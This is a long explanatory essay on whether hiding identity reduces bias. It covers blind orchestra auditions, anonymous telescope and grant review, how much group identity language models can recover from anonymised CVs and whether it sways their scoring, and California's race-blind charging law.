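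Pallesen and Gelman are right that the estimates are imprecise. Pallesen's use of the simple comparison is less convincing, because comparing the same woman's results with and without a screen isolates the screen's effect better than comparing different groups of applicants. But the two methods give effects in opposite directions, so the interpretation depends heavily on why they differ. Goldin and Rouse attribute the difference to the screen drawing in weaker female candidates, though they concede in a footnote that they couldn't demonstrate this.

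Sommers's point is weaker. The Australian reviewers were public servants who slightly favoured women in 2016, and a screen would be expected to have a different effect on conductors who distrusted women in 1970. Zubin Mehta, who led the Los Angeles and New York orchestras, is credited with saying "I just don't think women should be in an orchestra". (About 45% of the players New York hired under Mehta were women, so perhaps the conductor's views changed.)

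Faye Flam's *Blind auditions help women succeed* (The Japan Times, 2019) defends the study, arguing that noisy data don't show that the screen had no effect. Goldin told Flam that the 50% figure came from people who had auditioned both with and without a screen, and that it applied only to certain stages. The study's own abstract mentions the large standard errors and the persistent effect in the opposite direction, and its conclusion acknowledges that some of the main estimates fail standard tests. Goldin and Rouse asked readers to go by the weight of the evidence.

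The study gives some support to the view that screens helped women through the first round at a time when many conductors openly doubted women's ability. It doesn't establish that screens got more women hired, and its percentages are a poor basis for predicting what masking will do elsewhere. Confidence that screens worked depends heavily on how likely one already thought it was that these orchestras were discriminating. They very likely were, but the regressions don't add evidence of it.

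The New York Times reported an even more dramatic result from an experiment that, according to Pallesen's article, never took place. A recruiting firm was supposed to have sent out 5,000 CVs and found that 5% of women were offered interviews when their CVs included names and 54% when they didn't.

### Race and the screen

Goldin and Rouse could tell a musician's sex from the records but not race, so they could only suggest that the screen might also have helped minority players. Black musicians had once demanded screens. In 1968 the cellist Earl Madison brought a case against the New York Philharmonic, alleging that its auditions discriminated because they used no screen. The ruling cleared the orchestra of discrimination in hiring permanent players but not in hiring substitutes.

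In 2020 Anthony Tommasini, the chief classical music critic of the New York Times, argued that the screen had become an obstacle. Why Evolution Is True's *In view of continuing racial disparities, should orchestras eliminate "blind" auditions?* (2020) quotes his figures. In a 2014 study, 1.8% of players in top ensembles were Black and 2.5% were Latino. The New York Philharmonic had one Black player in 1969 and still had only one, out of 106. Tommasini thinks orchestras should take musicians' backgrounds and experiences into account because so many now play well enough. The post instead defends judging by the music alone.

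The figures show that screens haven't produced racially representative orchestras, but not that screens are the reason, because they don't include how many Black and Latino musicians audition. If few do, removing the screen can help only those few, and only if committees want to take race into account. Most finals in Goldin and Rouse's records took place without a screen, so music directors could already favour minority finalists. The disagreement is about the aim, since a screen helps committees treat equal performances equally, while Tommasini wants more equal outcomes and is prepared to treat players differently to get them.

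### Why a screen hides more than redaction

Goldin and Rouse concluded that trained listeners could very rarely recognise a candidate by ear. Candidates play short excerpts chosen in advance by the orchestra, usually for five to ten minutes, which leaves little room for individuality. Some orchestras roll out a carpet so that nobody can hear what shoes a candidate is wearing. Others ask women to take their shoes off while the personnel manager, whom the paper describes as a man, supplies the footsteps. Musicians and managers said that committee members who tried to guess were usually wrong, and one member's correct guess wouldn't settle the vote. This evidence comes from testimony rather than a test, but the reasoning is sound.

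A research paper gives a reader far more clues to its author's identity than a screened audition does. Goldin and Rouse list writing style, methods, sources and citations, all of which the author chose. A redactor can delete the name and phrases such as "our earlier work", but the topic and the argument have to stay because the reviewer is supposed to judge them.

The audition screen works well mainly because every candidate performs the same task. Standard application forms have the same advantage over redacted CVs, and an employer could go further by setting all applicants the same work sample. Masking identity is much harder for an AI mediator that receives free text than for an orchestra that uses a screen and lays carpet to muffle candidates' footsteps.

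### Telescope time

Astronomers have the longest record of what happens when reviewers of scientific work stop seeing names. They compete each year for time on the Hubble Space Telescope by sending proposals to a committee. Johnson and Kirk (2020), in *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias*, analysed 15,545 proposals over sixteen rounds. Proposals led by men succeeded 23% of the time, and those led by women 19%.

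The Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs the process, hid names in steps:

| Round | What reviewers could see |
|---|---|
| 11 to 21 | Full names, with the leader identified |
| 22 and 23 | No leader's name on the front page, but full names inside |
| 24 | Initials in place of first names |
| 25 | Team listed alphabetically, so the leader was hard to pick out |
| 26 | No names, and text written so as not to reveal the team |

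Johnson and Kirk estimate that men led by 5.0 points in rounds 11 to 21 and by 2.4 points in rounds 22 to 26, a reduction with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 5.1 points. They also found that before the changes, men reviewing for Hubble rated women's proposals slightly worse than men's, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and afterwards rated them alike. This resembles the French trial, where male recruiters passed over women only when CVs had names.

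But only round 26 was fully anonymous. In most of the "after" rounds, reviewers could still read the surnames, and in some they could also read the first names. Neill Reid, the institute official who had documented the gap, told Berkowitz (2021), in *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction*, that "nothing changed" after the early steps toward anonymity. If Reid is right, much of Johnson and Kirk's improvement must have come from the last round or from chance.

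*(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2020) reports that women had a higher success rate than men in that round for the first time in 18 years, 8.7% to 8.0%. Based on Johnson and Kirk's proposal counts for round 26, these rates work out to 12 successes out of 138 for women and 28 out of 351 for men. One fewer success for women would have eliminated their lead. The round was also unusual, with less than half the usual number of proposals and a much lower success rate.

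Men were ahead again in later rounds (27 to 29), according to *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024), a study of the European X-ray telescope XMM-Newton. Berkowitz puts the gap at about one point over the first three anonymous rounds, compared with about five before. Donahue's slides, *Dual Anonymous Proposal Review*, which draw on Reid's later data, describe the gap as reduced but not eliminated. Even so, *Picture an Astronomer* (2025) cites Johnson and Kirk for the claim that anonymity effectively removed the gap.

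Not all of a gap in success rates is due to bias. At the XMM-Newton space telescope, 41.5% of men's proposals and 37.7% of women's won observing time over twenty rounds. More experienced applicants do better, and the women who applied had, on average, finished their doctorates more recently. This difference in experience accounts for about one percentage point of the 3.8-point gap. Women had the higher success rate in five of the twenty rounds, so a single round in which they do better is weak evidence of a change.

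After Hubble made its proposal reviews anonymous, newcomers gained much more clearly than women did. Berkowitz reports that scientists who had never before led a successful proposal won 30% of the places in the first three anonymous rounds, up from around 5% in the previous decade. A change that large is hard to attribute to chance, but Donahue suggests that teams may have changed whom they name as leader. When reviewers could see names, a team had reason to name its most famous member, and now a junior scientist who did the work can take the credit. That would benefit the junior scientist without making any reviewer less biased. Donahue's slides also show that women who had finished their doctorates before 2000 did no better after the change, and possibly worse, although there were few of them.

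The ALMA observatory in Chile began hiding proposers' identities from reviewers in 2021. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, compared the rankings of more than 20,000 proposals from before and after the change. Men and women ranked about equally in both periods. The most experienced proposers, who had applied in every round, lost a good part of their advantage. ALMA replaced its review panels with individual reviewers at the same time, so Carpenter and Corvillón can't tell which change reduced that advantage. Proposers from East Asia also rose in the rankings, but not in the first anonymous round, so anonymity is unlikely to be the cause.

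Gender gaps can also vary between fields of astronomy. Williams (2026), in *An update to 'Allocating time on scientific platforms in outer space'*, studied 1,208 successful programmes on the James Webb telescope, whose reviewers do not see applicants' names. Men and women received similar hours overall, but men received roughly a fifth more time than comparable women for work on other galaxies and roughly an eighth less for work within our own. Williams has no data on rejected proposals, so the study doesn't show whether men or women were more likely to win time.

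Other institutions have followed Hubble. Berkowitz reports that in one NASA programme for analysing astrophysics data, women had been 26% of applicants but 16% of those with the top rankings. After anonymous review began, they were 31% of applicants and 32% of the top group. An Australian trial that started in 2020 extended the method beyond astronomy to four organisations whose facilities include supercomputers, particle accelerators and synchrotrons. It was due to run until mid-2022.

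The clearest change at Hubble and ALMA was that established scientists did less well than before, which makes sense if reviewers had been rewarding reputation more than penalising women. Favouring reputation is a kind of statistical discrimination, and not always a mistaken one, since a team that has done good work before may well do it again. Hubble's reviewers still see some of that information. They rank the science first and only then open a separate document on the team's expertise, which can lead them to downgrade a proposal. According to Donahue, this second step rarely if ever changes the outcome.

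### Grants, and a gap that needs no names

*An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers on peer review outcomes* (Nakamura et al., 2021) reports a controlled experiment on race by the US National Institutes of Health. The experiment used 1,200 past grant applications: 400 from Black scientists, 400 from White scientists matched to them, and 400 from White scientists chosen at random. Reviewers scored each application both in its original form and with identifying details redacted.

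In the original form, White applicants scored 0.20 of a standard deviation better than the matched Black applicants. Redaction halved the difference to 0.10 by lowering White applicants' scores, while Black applicants' scores stayed the same.

One explanation is a halo effect, in which a well-known name or university had raised some White applicants' scores above what their proposals deserved. The other is that redaction damaged the text. Applicants who expect reviewers to see their names write about their track records, and cutting those passages weakens a proposal. White applicants may have had more of that material to lose. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, and a deployer who redacts documents written to be read with names should expect the same ambiguity. Either way, Black applicants would gain if a funder ranked the redacted versions, because a grant depends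 on the order of the scores, not their level. The reviewers also worked alone and by post, whereas the agency normally discusses its strongest applications in a meeting.

The remaining gap may reflect reviewers' guesses about who the applicants were, since redaction made identifying them harder but not impossible. It may also reflect real differences between the proposals or in how they were written.

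*Is Blinded Review Enough?* (Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray, 2019) examined 6,794 proposals that American applicants submitted to the Gates Foundation from 2008 to 2017. The foundation funds early-stage research ideas based on short anonymous proposals. Women received significantly lower scores even though reviewers didn't know who had written each proposal. The reviewers' characteristics, the proposals' topics and the applicants' records could not explain the gap. The likely explanation is differences in how men and women wrote their proposals.

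The gap was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the words in the titles and descriptions. Women used narrow words, which are specific to one topic, more often than men did, while men more often used broad words, which appear in proposals of every kind. Reviewers preferred the broad words, but proposals that used them did not lead to better research, so reviewers were apparently responding to style rather than to a sign of quality.

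A reviewer in that study who liked sweeping language could have scored women lower without guessing anyone's gender, and hiding names more thoroughly would not have changed that. This problem differs from bias that occurs after a proposal reveals the applicant's gender, so it needs a different remedy. A funder could tell reviewers what to look for, or an AI mediator could rewrite every proposal in the same plain style. Nobody has shown that rewriting would work, and it may remove the detail that made a proposal good. The finding is also only a correlation between wording and scores, because Kolev and colleagues didn't change the words in a proposal and measure the effect on its score.

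### How often reviewers work out who wrote it

The economist Rebecca Blank ran an early experiment on blind review at the *American Economic Review*, which randomly sent some submissions to referees with the authors' names and some without. Referees who didn't get the names could still tell who wrote nearly half the papers. Hiding names made referees more critical overall, but it didn't change women's results significantly more than men's.

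Later evidence from computer science is more encouraging. Le Goues and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, asked reviewers at three software conferences to guess who wrote the papers they were reviewing. Between 74% and 90% of the reviews contained no correct guess. Reviewers who considered themselves experts on a paper's topic guessed more often, but their guesses were no more likely to be right.

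The two results aren't strictly comparable. Economists in Blank's time circulated drafts and presented them at seminars for years before publication, so a referee might already have read the paper. Where authors post their work online before submitting it, a reviewer can find their names in seconds. Astronomers have a similar problem in small specialisms, and Carpenter told Berkowitz that it is still sometimes obvious which team is behind an ALMA proposal.

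Reviewers can most easily identify people whose work they already know, so this kind of recognition should preserve the advantages of famous researchers and have little effect on newcomers. It may also matter less than the rates of correct guesses suggest. NASA's reviewers said they felt freer to concentrate on the science even when they could guess the team, and Hubble's panels have a neutral observer who steps in if the discussion drifts towards the people. But a reviewer can suspect that an author is a woman, or isn't a native speaker of English, without being able to guess who the author is, and counting correct names doesn't measure these suspicions.

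## How much identity survives in anonymised CVs

A recruiter reading an anonymised CV may still be able to tell that the applicant is a woman and that her family is Turkish. Researchers measure how easily this can happen by masking a set of CVs, asking a person or a model to guess each applicant's group, and comparing the accuracy of the guesses with chance. Recoverability is higher when the guesses are more accurate.

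The best-known early case is a CV-screening tool that Amazon abandoned. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) describes how the tool learned from past hiring to rate men's CVs higher. It was not given applicants' gender, but it used clues such as the words "executed" and "captured". De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) found that models predicting people's occupations from online biographies still treated men and women differently after the researchers removed names and pronouns.

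### Scoring the guesses

AUC suits a classifier that gives each CV a probability. When the guesser only names a group, researchers often use F1, which combines precision and recall. For women, precision is the share of CVs labelled as women's that do belong to women, and recall is the share of women's CVs that the guesser labelled as women's.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 60 CVs in a pile belong to women, and a guesser labels 50 CVs as women's and is right about 40 of them. Precision is 80% (40 of 50), recall is 67% (40 of 60), and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.73. With several groups, researchers usually average the F1 scores for each group. A perfect guesser scores 1. With four equally common groups, random guessing scores about 0.25, and always naming the same group scores 0.10.

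Accuracy can mislead when one group is larger than the other. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) hid the names in 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology training programme and changed every male word to its female counterpart, so that "he" became "she". Their classifiers then predicted the applicant's gender with up to 68% accuracy, but 69% of the letters were for men, so always predicting "man" would have been slightly more accurate. Always predicting "man" would give an average F1 of only about 0.41, which makes F1 the better guide here. Alexander and colleagues conclude that their classifiers did beat chance, but the accuracy figure alone does not show this.

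### Singapore CVs with languages and hobbies left in

Tan and colleagues tested 18 language models on CVs without names. They collected 100 job advertisements in Singapore and had a model write one CV for each, with realistic weaknesses such as slightly too little experience. They then added a section of languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies chosen to suggest a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. They made five versions for each of these eight groups and kept one CV without the section, giving 41 otherwise identical CVs per job and 4,100 in all.

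Models asked to guess the applicant's group were nearly always right, although the paper shows these results for only three of the 18. F1 ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. For one of the three, Gemini 3 Flash, F1 for ethnicity was 0.13 without the extra section and about 0.97 once the CV listed languages. The model needed more clues to guess gender, with F1 rising from 0.47 with languages alone to 0.77 when the researchers added activities, 0.86 when they added volunteering and 0.98 when they added hobbies.

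People could also infer ethnicity and gender from anonymised CVs. Tan and colleagues recruited 32 professionals through a contact at a Singapore public-sector organisation and showed each of them five CVs, revealing the extra section one line at a time. Before participants saw any of that section, F1 was 0.20 for ethnicity and 0.42 for gender. Once they had seen all of it, F1 was 1.00 and 0.96. The gender score overstates how often they could identify gender, because it must exclude the 22.5% of CVs for which they still answered "cannot determine". If those answers counted as misses, F1 could not exceed about 0.87.

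These results are probably close to the upper limit of what human readers can infer. The participants knew they had to guess, and the CVs contained deliberate stereotypes, such as mosque volunteering for Malay men and baking for women. Recruiters may not look for such clues, and French recruiters seem to have largely overlooked the feminine job titles left in anonymised CVs. The participants also didn't choose whom to interview, so their answers don't show whether recognising someone's ethnicity would have changed how they treated that person.

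### How much the models' preferences differed

To see whether the clues affected decisions, Tan and colleagues had each model compare a CV with the extra section to the CV for the same job that lacked it. A win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5, so a model that ignored the section would average 0.5. The table gives averages over the 18 models.

| Type of job | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
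| Mostly done by men | 0.592 | 0.581 | 0.562 | 0.556 |
| Mostly done by women | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.603 |
| Mixed | 0.648 | 0.608 | 0.593 | 0.580 |

Including a section on hobbies and languages in the CV helped every group, raising the average to about 0.60. The differences between the ethnic groups suggested by the section were smaller than this increase, at 0.04 to 0.07.

In a second test, the models scored each CV from 1 to 100, and the CVs with the highest score for each job made the shortlist. On average, groups got the top score about 30% of the time, and the gap between the best-placed and worst-placed groups was typically 6.3 percentage points. Chinese men most often came first and Malay women did worst. Asking the models to explain their decisions didn't reliably narrow the gaps.

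The added details, which Tan and colleagues treat as irrelevant to the jobs, weren't equally impressive. In their list of activities, seven of the ten Chinese versions include a leadership role or rank, such as team captain, chess club president or cadet sergeant, compared with three of the ten Caucasian versions, one of the ten Indian versions and none of the Malay ones. A model that gave weight to leadership experience and none to ethnicity would therefore tend to put Chinese applicants first and Malay and Indian applicants last, much as the models in the study did.

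The researchers' best answer to this objection is a smaller test with four models, in which the CVs differed only in the line listing languages. The version listing Mandarin won most often in all four models, but the size of the effect varied widely. GPT-5 mini gave the Mandarin version a win rate of 0.890 against a CV with no language line. The gap between its best-placed and worst-placed languages was 0.133, compared with 0.008 for a small Mistral model.

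Even this test can't fully separate ethnicity from usefulness to the employer. Tan and colleagues excluded advertisements that required a particular language, but about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so a recruiter could still reasonably think Mandarin would help with customers. A recruiter in Cologne could think the same about Elif's Turkish.

### Australian CVs with languages held constant

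Tan and colleagues couldn't test whether an employer could hide ethnicity by deleting only the language line, because they removed clues in a fixed order and took languages out last. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) held languages constant by listing only English on every CV. They wrote 20 CVs for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. One version of each CV had no clues to ethnicity, and the rest described community work, activities and interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese applicant.

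Nine open-weight (publicly downloadable) models then guessed the applicant's background or answered that they couldn't tell. On average, they named the intended group for 75.7% of the CVs, compared with 20% for random guesses among five groups. This is the share of correct answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the F1 scores from Singapore. But it shows that deleting the language line still leaves plenty of clues in the text.

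The average covers both obvious and faint clues, and models did much better with the obvious ones. A third of the versions with clues had explicit ones, and every model recognised the group in all of these. With the subtlest clues, the rate ranged from 8.6% for the worst model to 69.0% for the best. Without the explicit versions, the overall average would fall to about 64%. The average therefore depends on how many versions with obvious clues the researchers included, and isn't an estimate of the share of real applicants whose group a model would identify.

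### An adverse ratio that depends on the answer format

Chen and Xiao also examined how a test's design can make a model look biased. They ran 41,717 comparisons in which models judged pairs of CVs, and varied whether the models could declare a tie.

When the models had to pick one CV from a pair, they overwhelmingly chose whichever came first. They also tended to prefer a CV with an extra section to one without, especially if the section pointed to no particular group. When a minority CV competed against the Anglo version, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39. If every pair had exactly one winner, the minority CV won about 28% of the time and the Anglo CV 72%. American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, so an auditor would regard this as severe.

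The ratio disappeared once the models could declare a tie, which seven of the nine did in at least 94% of comparisons. Those seven had only a very slight tendency to favour one CV over the other, and the forced choice had turned it into a win.

Chen and Xiao call the ratio spurious. That is fair if the question is how much worse a model rates minority applicants, but it is less reassuring for an employer whose system does force a choice, for example by ranking applicants for the last interview place. Chen and Xiao describe showing each pair in both orders, in which case a habit of picking the first CV would favour each side equally and couldn't by itself produce a split of 28 to 72, so something in the content influenced the choices. An employer could avoid this by letting the model declare ties and then drawing lots.

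When the models scored CVs one at a time, Chen and Xiao estimated that any general difference between minority and Anglo versions was less than 0.13 points out of 100. They also asked the models whether to shortlist each applicant, but most models shortlisted everyone, so their decisions could not reveal a difference between groups. The scores are better evidence, although an average across groups and models could hide effects that go in opposite directions.

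### Why a correct guess need not change the decision

The formula for fairness through unawareness implies that a clue to an applicant's group matters only if knowing the group would change the judge's rating. A model may identify an applicant's ethnicity very accurately when asked, yet not use it when scoring a CV.

Keita and colleagues checked whether four of their models recognised the groups that a set of unmasked CVs was meant to represent. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions correctly at least 98.5% of the time. Yet differences in estimated salary by race were less consistent across models than differences by gender.

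The same experiment shows that applicants could still be treated unequally even if their identity were hard to recover from their CVs. When Keita and colleagues kept the name, title and pronouns the same and changed only the descriptions, stereotypically male wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role they tested. The models may simply have associated "technical lead" with higher pay than "people manager", much as the Gates Foundation's reviewers preferred broad words without knowing who had written them.

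### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies, from Singapore and Australia, found that models can recognise ethnicity in a CV without a name. Their results on scoring conflict less than they seem to, because a tiny difference in average scores can produce a noticeable difference in who comes top. Suppose a model gives every CV either 80 or 81 points, and that 30 out of 100 CVs from one group get 81, compared with 24 out of 100 from another. The average scores differ by only 0.06 points, well within Chen and Xiao's limit. But the groups' chances of getting the top score differ by 6 percentage points, about the size of the gap that Tan and colleagues found.

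One of the two real disagreements between the studies is about how often models tie. Tan and colleagues also allowed ties, so a forced choice can't explain their results. If a model ties 94% of the time, its win rate must be between 0.47 and 0.53, but the average in Singapore was about 0.60. The choice of models may explain the difference. Chen and Xiao used fairly small open-weight models, while Tan and colleagues included commercial ones, and the language test showed how much GPT-5 mini and a small Mistral model could differ.

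The Singapore and Australian results also differ on whether models consistently favour the same groups. In Singapore, the 18 models ranked the eight groups in moderately to strongly similar orders, while in Australia the order varied unpredictably between models. The unequal leadership roles could have produced some of the agreement in Singapore, since every model received the same details. The Australian ranking is based on only 20 base CVs, which may be too few to reveal a stable order.

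The CVs also differed in strength. The Australian CVs met every essential requirement for the job, which helps explain why most models shortlisted all of them, while the Singapore CVs had deliberate weaknesses. A small bias does the most harm to applicants near the cut-off, and the Australian study had few of them.

Tan and colleagues also checked whether telling the models to use the full range of scores had exaggerated trivial differences. They repeated the test on four models with an instruction to give identical candidates identical scores, and the average gap between the best-placed and worst-placed groups fell only from 6.7 to 6.1 percentage points.

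The evidence that a model can recognise an applicant's group is much stronger than the evidence that it will mark the applicant down for it. The effects on scores are small in both studies, but at least one widely used model reacted strongly to a single line about languages, so an employer can't assume that its own model would be unaffected.

### Real CVs and the cost of deleting more

Both 2026 studies used planted clues, so they don't show how much identity survives in CVs that people write for themselves. Parasurama and Sedoc used about 709,000 real applications to eight American IT firms. Male and female applicants often have different careers, so they paired each man's CV with that of a woman who had a similar degree, skills and length of experience. They then deleted more and more of the text and measured how well a classifier could still guess gender.

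| What the researchers had removed | Type of classifier | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same as in the row above | Language model | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing terms | Language model | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most revealing terms | Language model | 0.54 |

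Deleting hobbies made almost no difference here, although they had been strong clues in Singapore. Real applicants' hobbies may be less stereotyped than those on the researchers' list, or the rest of the CV may already have contained the same information. A human reader might notice revealing words such as "scout", "ballet" and the Greek letters in the names of American student societies, but would probably overlook "promptly", which indicated women, and "aggressively", which indicated men.

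How well a CV appears to be masked also depends on the classifier used to test it. On the same text, replacing the word-count classifier with a language model raised the AUC from 0.75 to 0.82. A low AUC therefore shows only that the classifier tested did poorly at inferring identity from the text.

For the same reason, the figure of 0.54 is probably too optimistic. Parasurama and Sedoc trained the language model before deleting the 40,000 terms and didn't retrain it afterwards. A classifier trained on the masked text could have learned to use the remaining clues. Alexander and colleagues did retrain theirs after removing the most revealing words from the recommendation letters, such as "emotional" and "humanitarian" for women. Accuracy fell by at most 5.5% and F1 by at most 2.7%, and the classifiers still beat chance. They had removed far fewer words, so the two results aren't directly comparable,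 but a deployer can better measure what is left by retraining the classifier on the masked text.

Deleting more of a CV also removes information relevant to the job. Parasurama and Sedoc trained a second model to predict which applicants the firms had called back. They could lower the AUC for predicting gender to about 0.7 without making the callback predictions worse, but deleting more made them less accurate, so no version of the CV hid gender completely without weakening the screening model. Some loss of accuracy might be welcome, because the firms' callbacks may have been biased, and a model that predicts them less well isn't necessarily worse at finding good workers.

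### When the mediator does the writing

A mediator that rewrites CVs could avoid this problem by expressing the same qualifications in uniform language, but the experiment by Leininger and colleagues showed that it can also add clues to identity. The German job profiles they used contained no information about gender or ethnicity, so any trace of either in the finished CVs came from the name given to the model.

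Each model wrote 1,200 CVs, from 30 profiles and 40 names. The AUCs for gender were 0.900 and 0.915 for the CVs by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 0.754 for those by the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, an open-weight model. The AUCs for telling German from Turkish names were between 0.499 and 0.540 for all three models, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The classifiers identified gender from very few words, about five for GPT-4o-mini and seven for Gemini. *Fachkraft*, the neutral word for a specialist, pointed to a woman in every run. The clue for men was the word pair *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* (male and female specialist) for GPT-4o-mini and *Profi* (short for "professional") for Gemini.

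Part of this leak occurred because the researchers merged *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* into a single form but left *Fachkraft* as a separate word. If a model wrote *Fachmann* for men and *Fachkraft* for women, their CVs still differed after the clean-up. Merging all three words would remove that clue, but somebody would have to find the equivalent clues for every model and every language.

A recruiter who reads *Fachkraft* in one CV is unlikely to conclude that the applicant is a woman, since many employers use this ordinary German word for everyone. Its association with women becomes visible only across hundreds of CVs. The risk is greater if a second model trained on biased past decisions screens the rewritten CVs, because it could detect the association without anyone noticing.

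The simplest precaution is for the Cologne mediator to delete Elif's name before the language model sees her CV, rather than afterwards, so that the name can't affect the wording. Leininger and colleagues likewise advise applicants who use a model to leave their names out of the prompt. The model could still write about Elif differently because of clues that remain in the CV, such as her maternity leave.

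Anonymised CVs may still reveal some applicants' ethnicity, even though the classifier couldn't detect it in this experiment. In GPT-4o-mini's CVs, the word the classifier most often picked as a sign of ethnicity was *Muttersprache* (mother tongue), mainly in phrases like "Turkish (mother tongue)". The models had instructions to fill gaps in the profile with realistic assumptions, so GPT-4o-mini may sometimes have invented a mother tongue to fit a Turkish name. This can't have happened often enough to raise the AUC, but it would completely undo the masking for the applicants affected.

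### Summaries that leave out the name

A recruiter may get only a short summary instead of a whole CV. For *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million such summaries. Each candidate appeared under eight names that suggested a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. The first three sentences of each summary had to report facts from the CV, and the fourth had to explain how well the person suited the job. The instructions also required neutral wording, and almost none of the summaries included the name or a gendered pronoun.

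The factual sentences hardly changed with the name. The fourth sentence changed more, at least in the three open-weight models. When a candidate for chief executive had an Asian woman's name, for example, Llama wrote that she had "the ability to direct staff". When the same candidate had a Black man's name, the summary referred to "staff management", which sounds more like something he had already done.

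Nghiem and colleagues then had two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, rate each candidate's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The table covers summaries written by Gemma and shows how often the same candidate's ratings differed by at least two points across the eight names.

| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original CV | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Fourth sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% |
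| Whole summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

With the original CVs, the judges consistently rated some racial groups higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini read only the fourth sentence of a summary that hid the name, its ratings showed no detectable pattern of this kind. But individual ratings became more erratic. A candidate could lose two points because of a name the judge never saw, and an audit that compared only group averages would miss this.

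Most of the erratic cases had little to do with identity. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name shifted the fourth sentence a great deal, rerunning the model with the same name did too. The model had no consistent assessment of these candidates. The judges were also models, and human recruiters may pay more or less attention to such nuances. But ratings were much steadier when based on the whole summary than on the fourth sentence alone, so a mediator that passed on only the factual sentences would leave out the part that depends most on the name.

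## Race-blind charging in California

California's prosecutors are the largest documented case of people judging others whose identities AI has masked. When police arrest someone, they send a report to a prosecutor, who decides whether to charge that person with a crime. Since January 2025, state law has required prosecutors to make a first decision on most cases without knowing the race of anyone involved. Many read reports that a language model has redacted. In 2025 they used one such system, bc2, on at least 119,030 cases.

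California prosecutors see the full file before the charging decision becomes final, whereas employers in the hiring trials learned who the applicants were only after choosing whom to interview.

### Two decisions on each case

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2778* (2022), which passed unanimously, requires every county and city office that prosecutes felonies or misdemeanours to remove direct means of identifying the race of suspects, victims and witnesses. According to Walia and colleagues, this covers explicit mentions of race or ethnicity, people's names, and descriptions of skin colour or complexion. An office can use software or have staff do the work by hand, as long as those staff play no part in charging the case. It needs to redact only the narrative, the officer's free-text account of what happened, according to the Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging*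 (2026), a ruling on who pays for the scheme.

A prosecutor reads the redacted report and decides only whether the case should be charged. After reading the full file, including any photographs and video, the same prosecutor makes the final decision and picks the specific charges. If the two decisions differ, the prosecutor must record why. Once the case is over, the office generally must disclose that explanation to anyone who asks.

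Offices may exclude some kinds of cases from race-blind charging, including homicides, hate crimes, domestic violence, sex crimes, gang crimes and fights caught on video. In a hate crime, for example, race is part of what the prosecutor has to judge.

Prosecutors know the suspect's race when they make the final decision, so the mask can affect that decision only indirectly. A prosecutor who has already written "don't charge" may hesitate to reverse that without a good reason. But Alex Chohlas-Wood, who co-directs the lab behind bc2, says in *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025) that prosecutors have leeway to change their minds, partly because they can point to the extra evidence in the full file.

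The law masks race when prosecutors decide whether to charge someone, but not when they choose the charges. In a study of 36,659 people in the federal system, Starr and Rehavi traced sentencing gaps between Black and White defendants mainly to prosecutors' initial choice of charges, specifically those with mandatory minimum sentences. If the same is true in California, the choice of charges may matter more than the decision to charge.

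### The San Francisco pilot

The Computational Policy Lab first tried its race-redaction software in San Francisco and Yolo County, according to its *Mitigating bias in charging decisions with automated race redaction*. The San Francisco pilot began in 2019 under District Attorney George Gascón and lasted a few months. Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) report the pilot's results in *Blind Justice* without naming the city.

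The 2019 system found details to redact using fixed search patterns, lists of local streets and neighbourhoods, and name-recognition software. It replaced each detail with a label so a reader could still tell the victim from the suspect. A member of the research team read redacted reports in pairs and tried to pick the one with a Black suspect, with an AUC of 0.70. A model given only the alleged offences reached 0.63, and one given the redacted reports reached 0.75. With everything in the file except the race field, the AUC was 0.92.

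The researchers could only partly randomise which cases prosecutors reviewed in redacted form. A computer selected up to 20 felony cases a day, but a supervisor could reassign them and prosecutors could skip the redacted review. Prosecutors completed just over 400 redacted reviews, out of about 4,000 cases in the period. The table shows how often they eventually charged the suspect, with 95% intervals.

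| Suspect | Redacted review first | No redacted review |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 52% (44–60) | 56% (53–59) |
| Hispanic | 68% (59–76) | 51% (47–55) |
| White | 55% (45–64) | 49% (46–52) |
| All | 57% (52–61) | 52% (50–54) |

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe the differences as generally small, which is fair for most of the comparisons, but Hispanic suspects were 17 percentage points more likely to be charged after a redacted review. The redacted cases weren't a true random sample, and after the researchers adjusted for the type of crime, the prosecutor and other factors, chance could explain the difference. They also had to infer who was Hispanic partly from surnames.

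The pilot was unlikely to show that masking reduces bias, because the office's charging decisions seem to have had little bias already. In the six years before the pilot, the office charged Black and Hispanic suspects at about the same rate as White suspects in similar cases. That comparison takes the offences alleged by the police as given, so it can't detect bias in those allegations.

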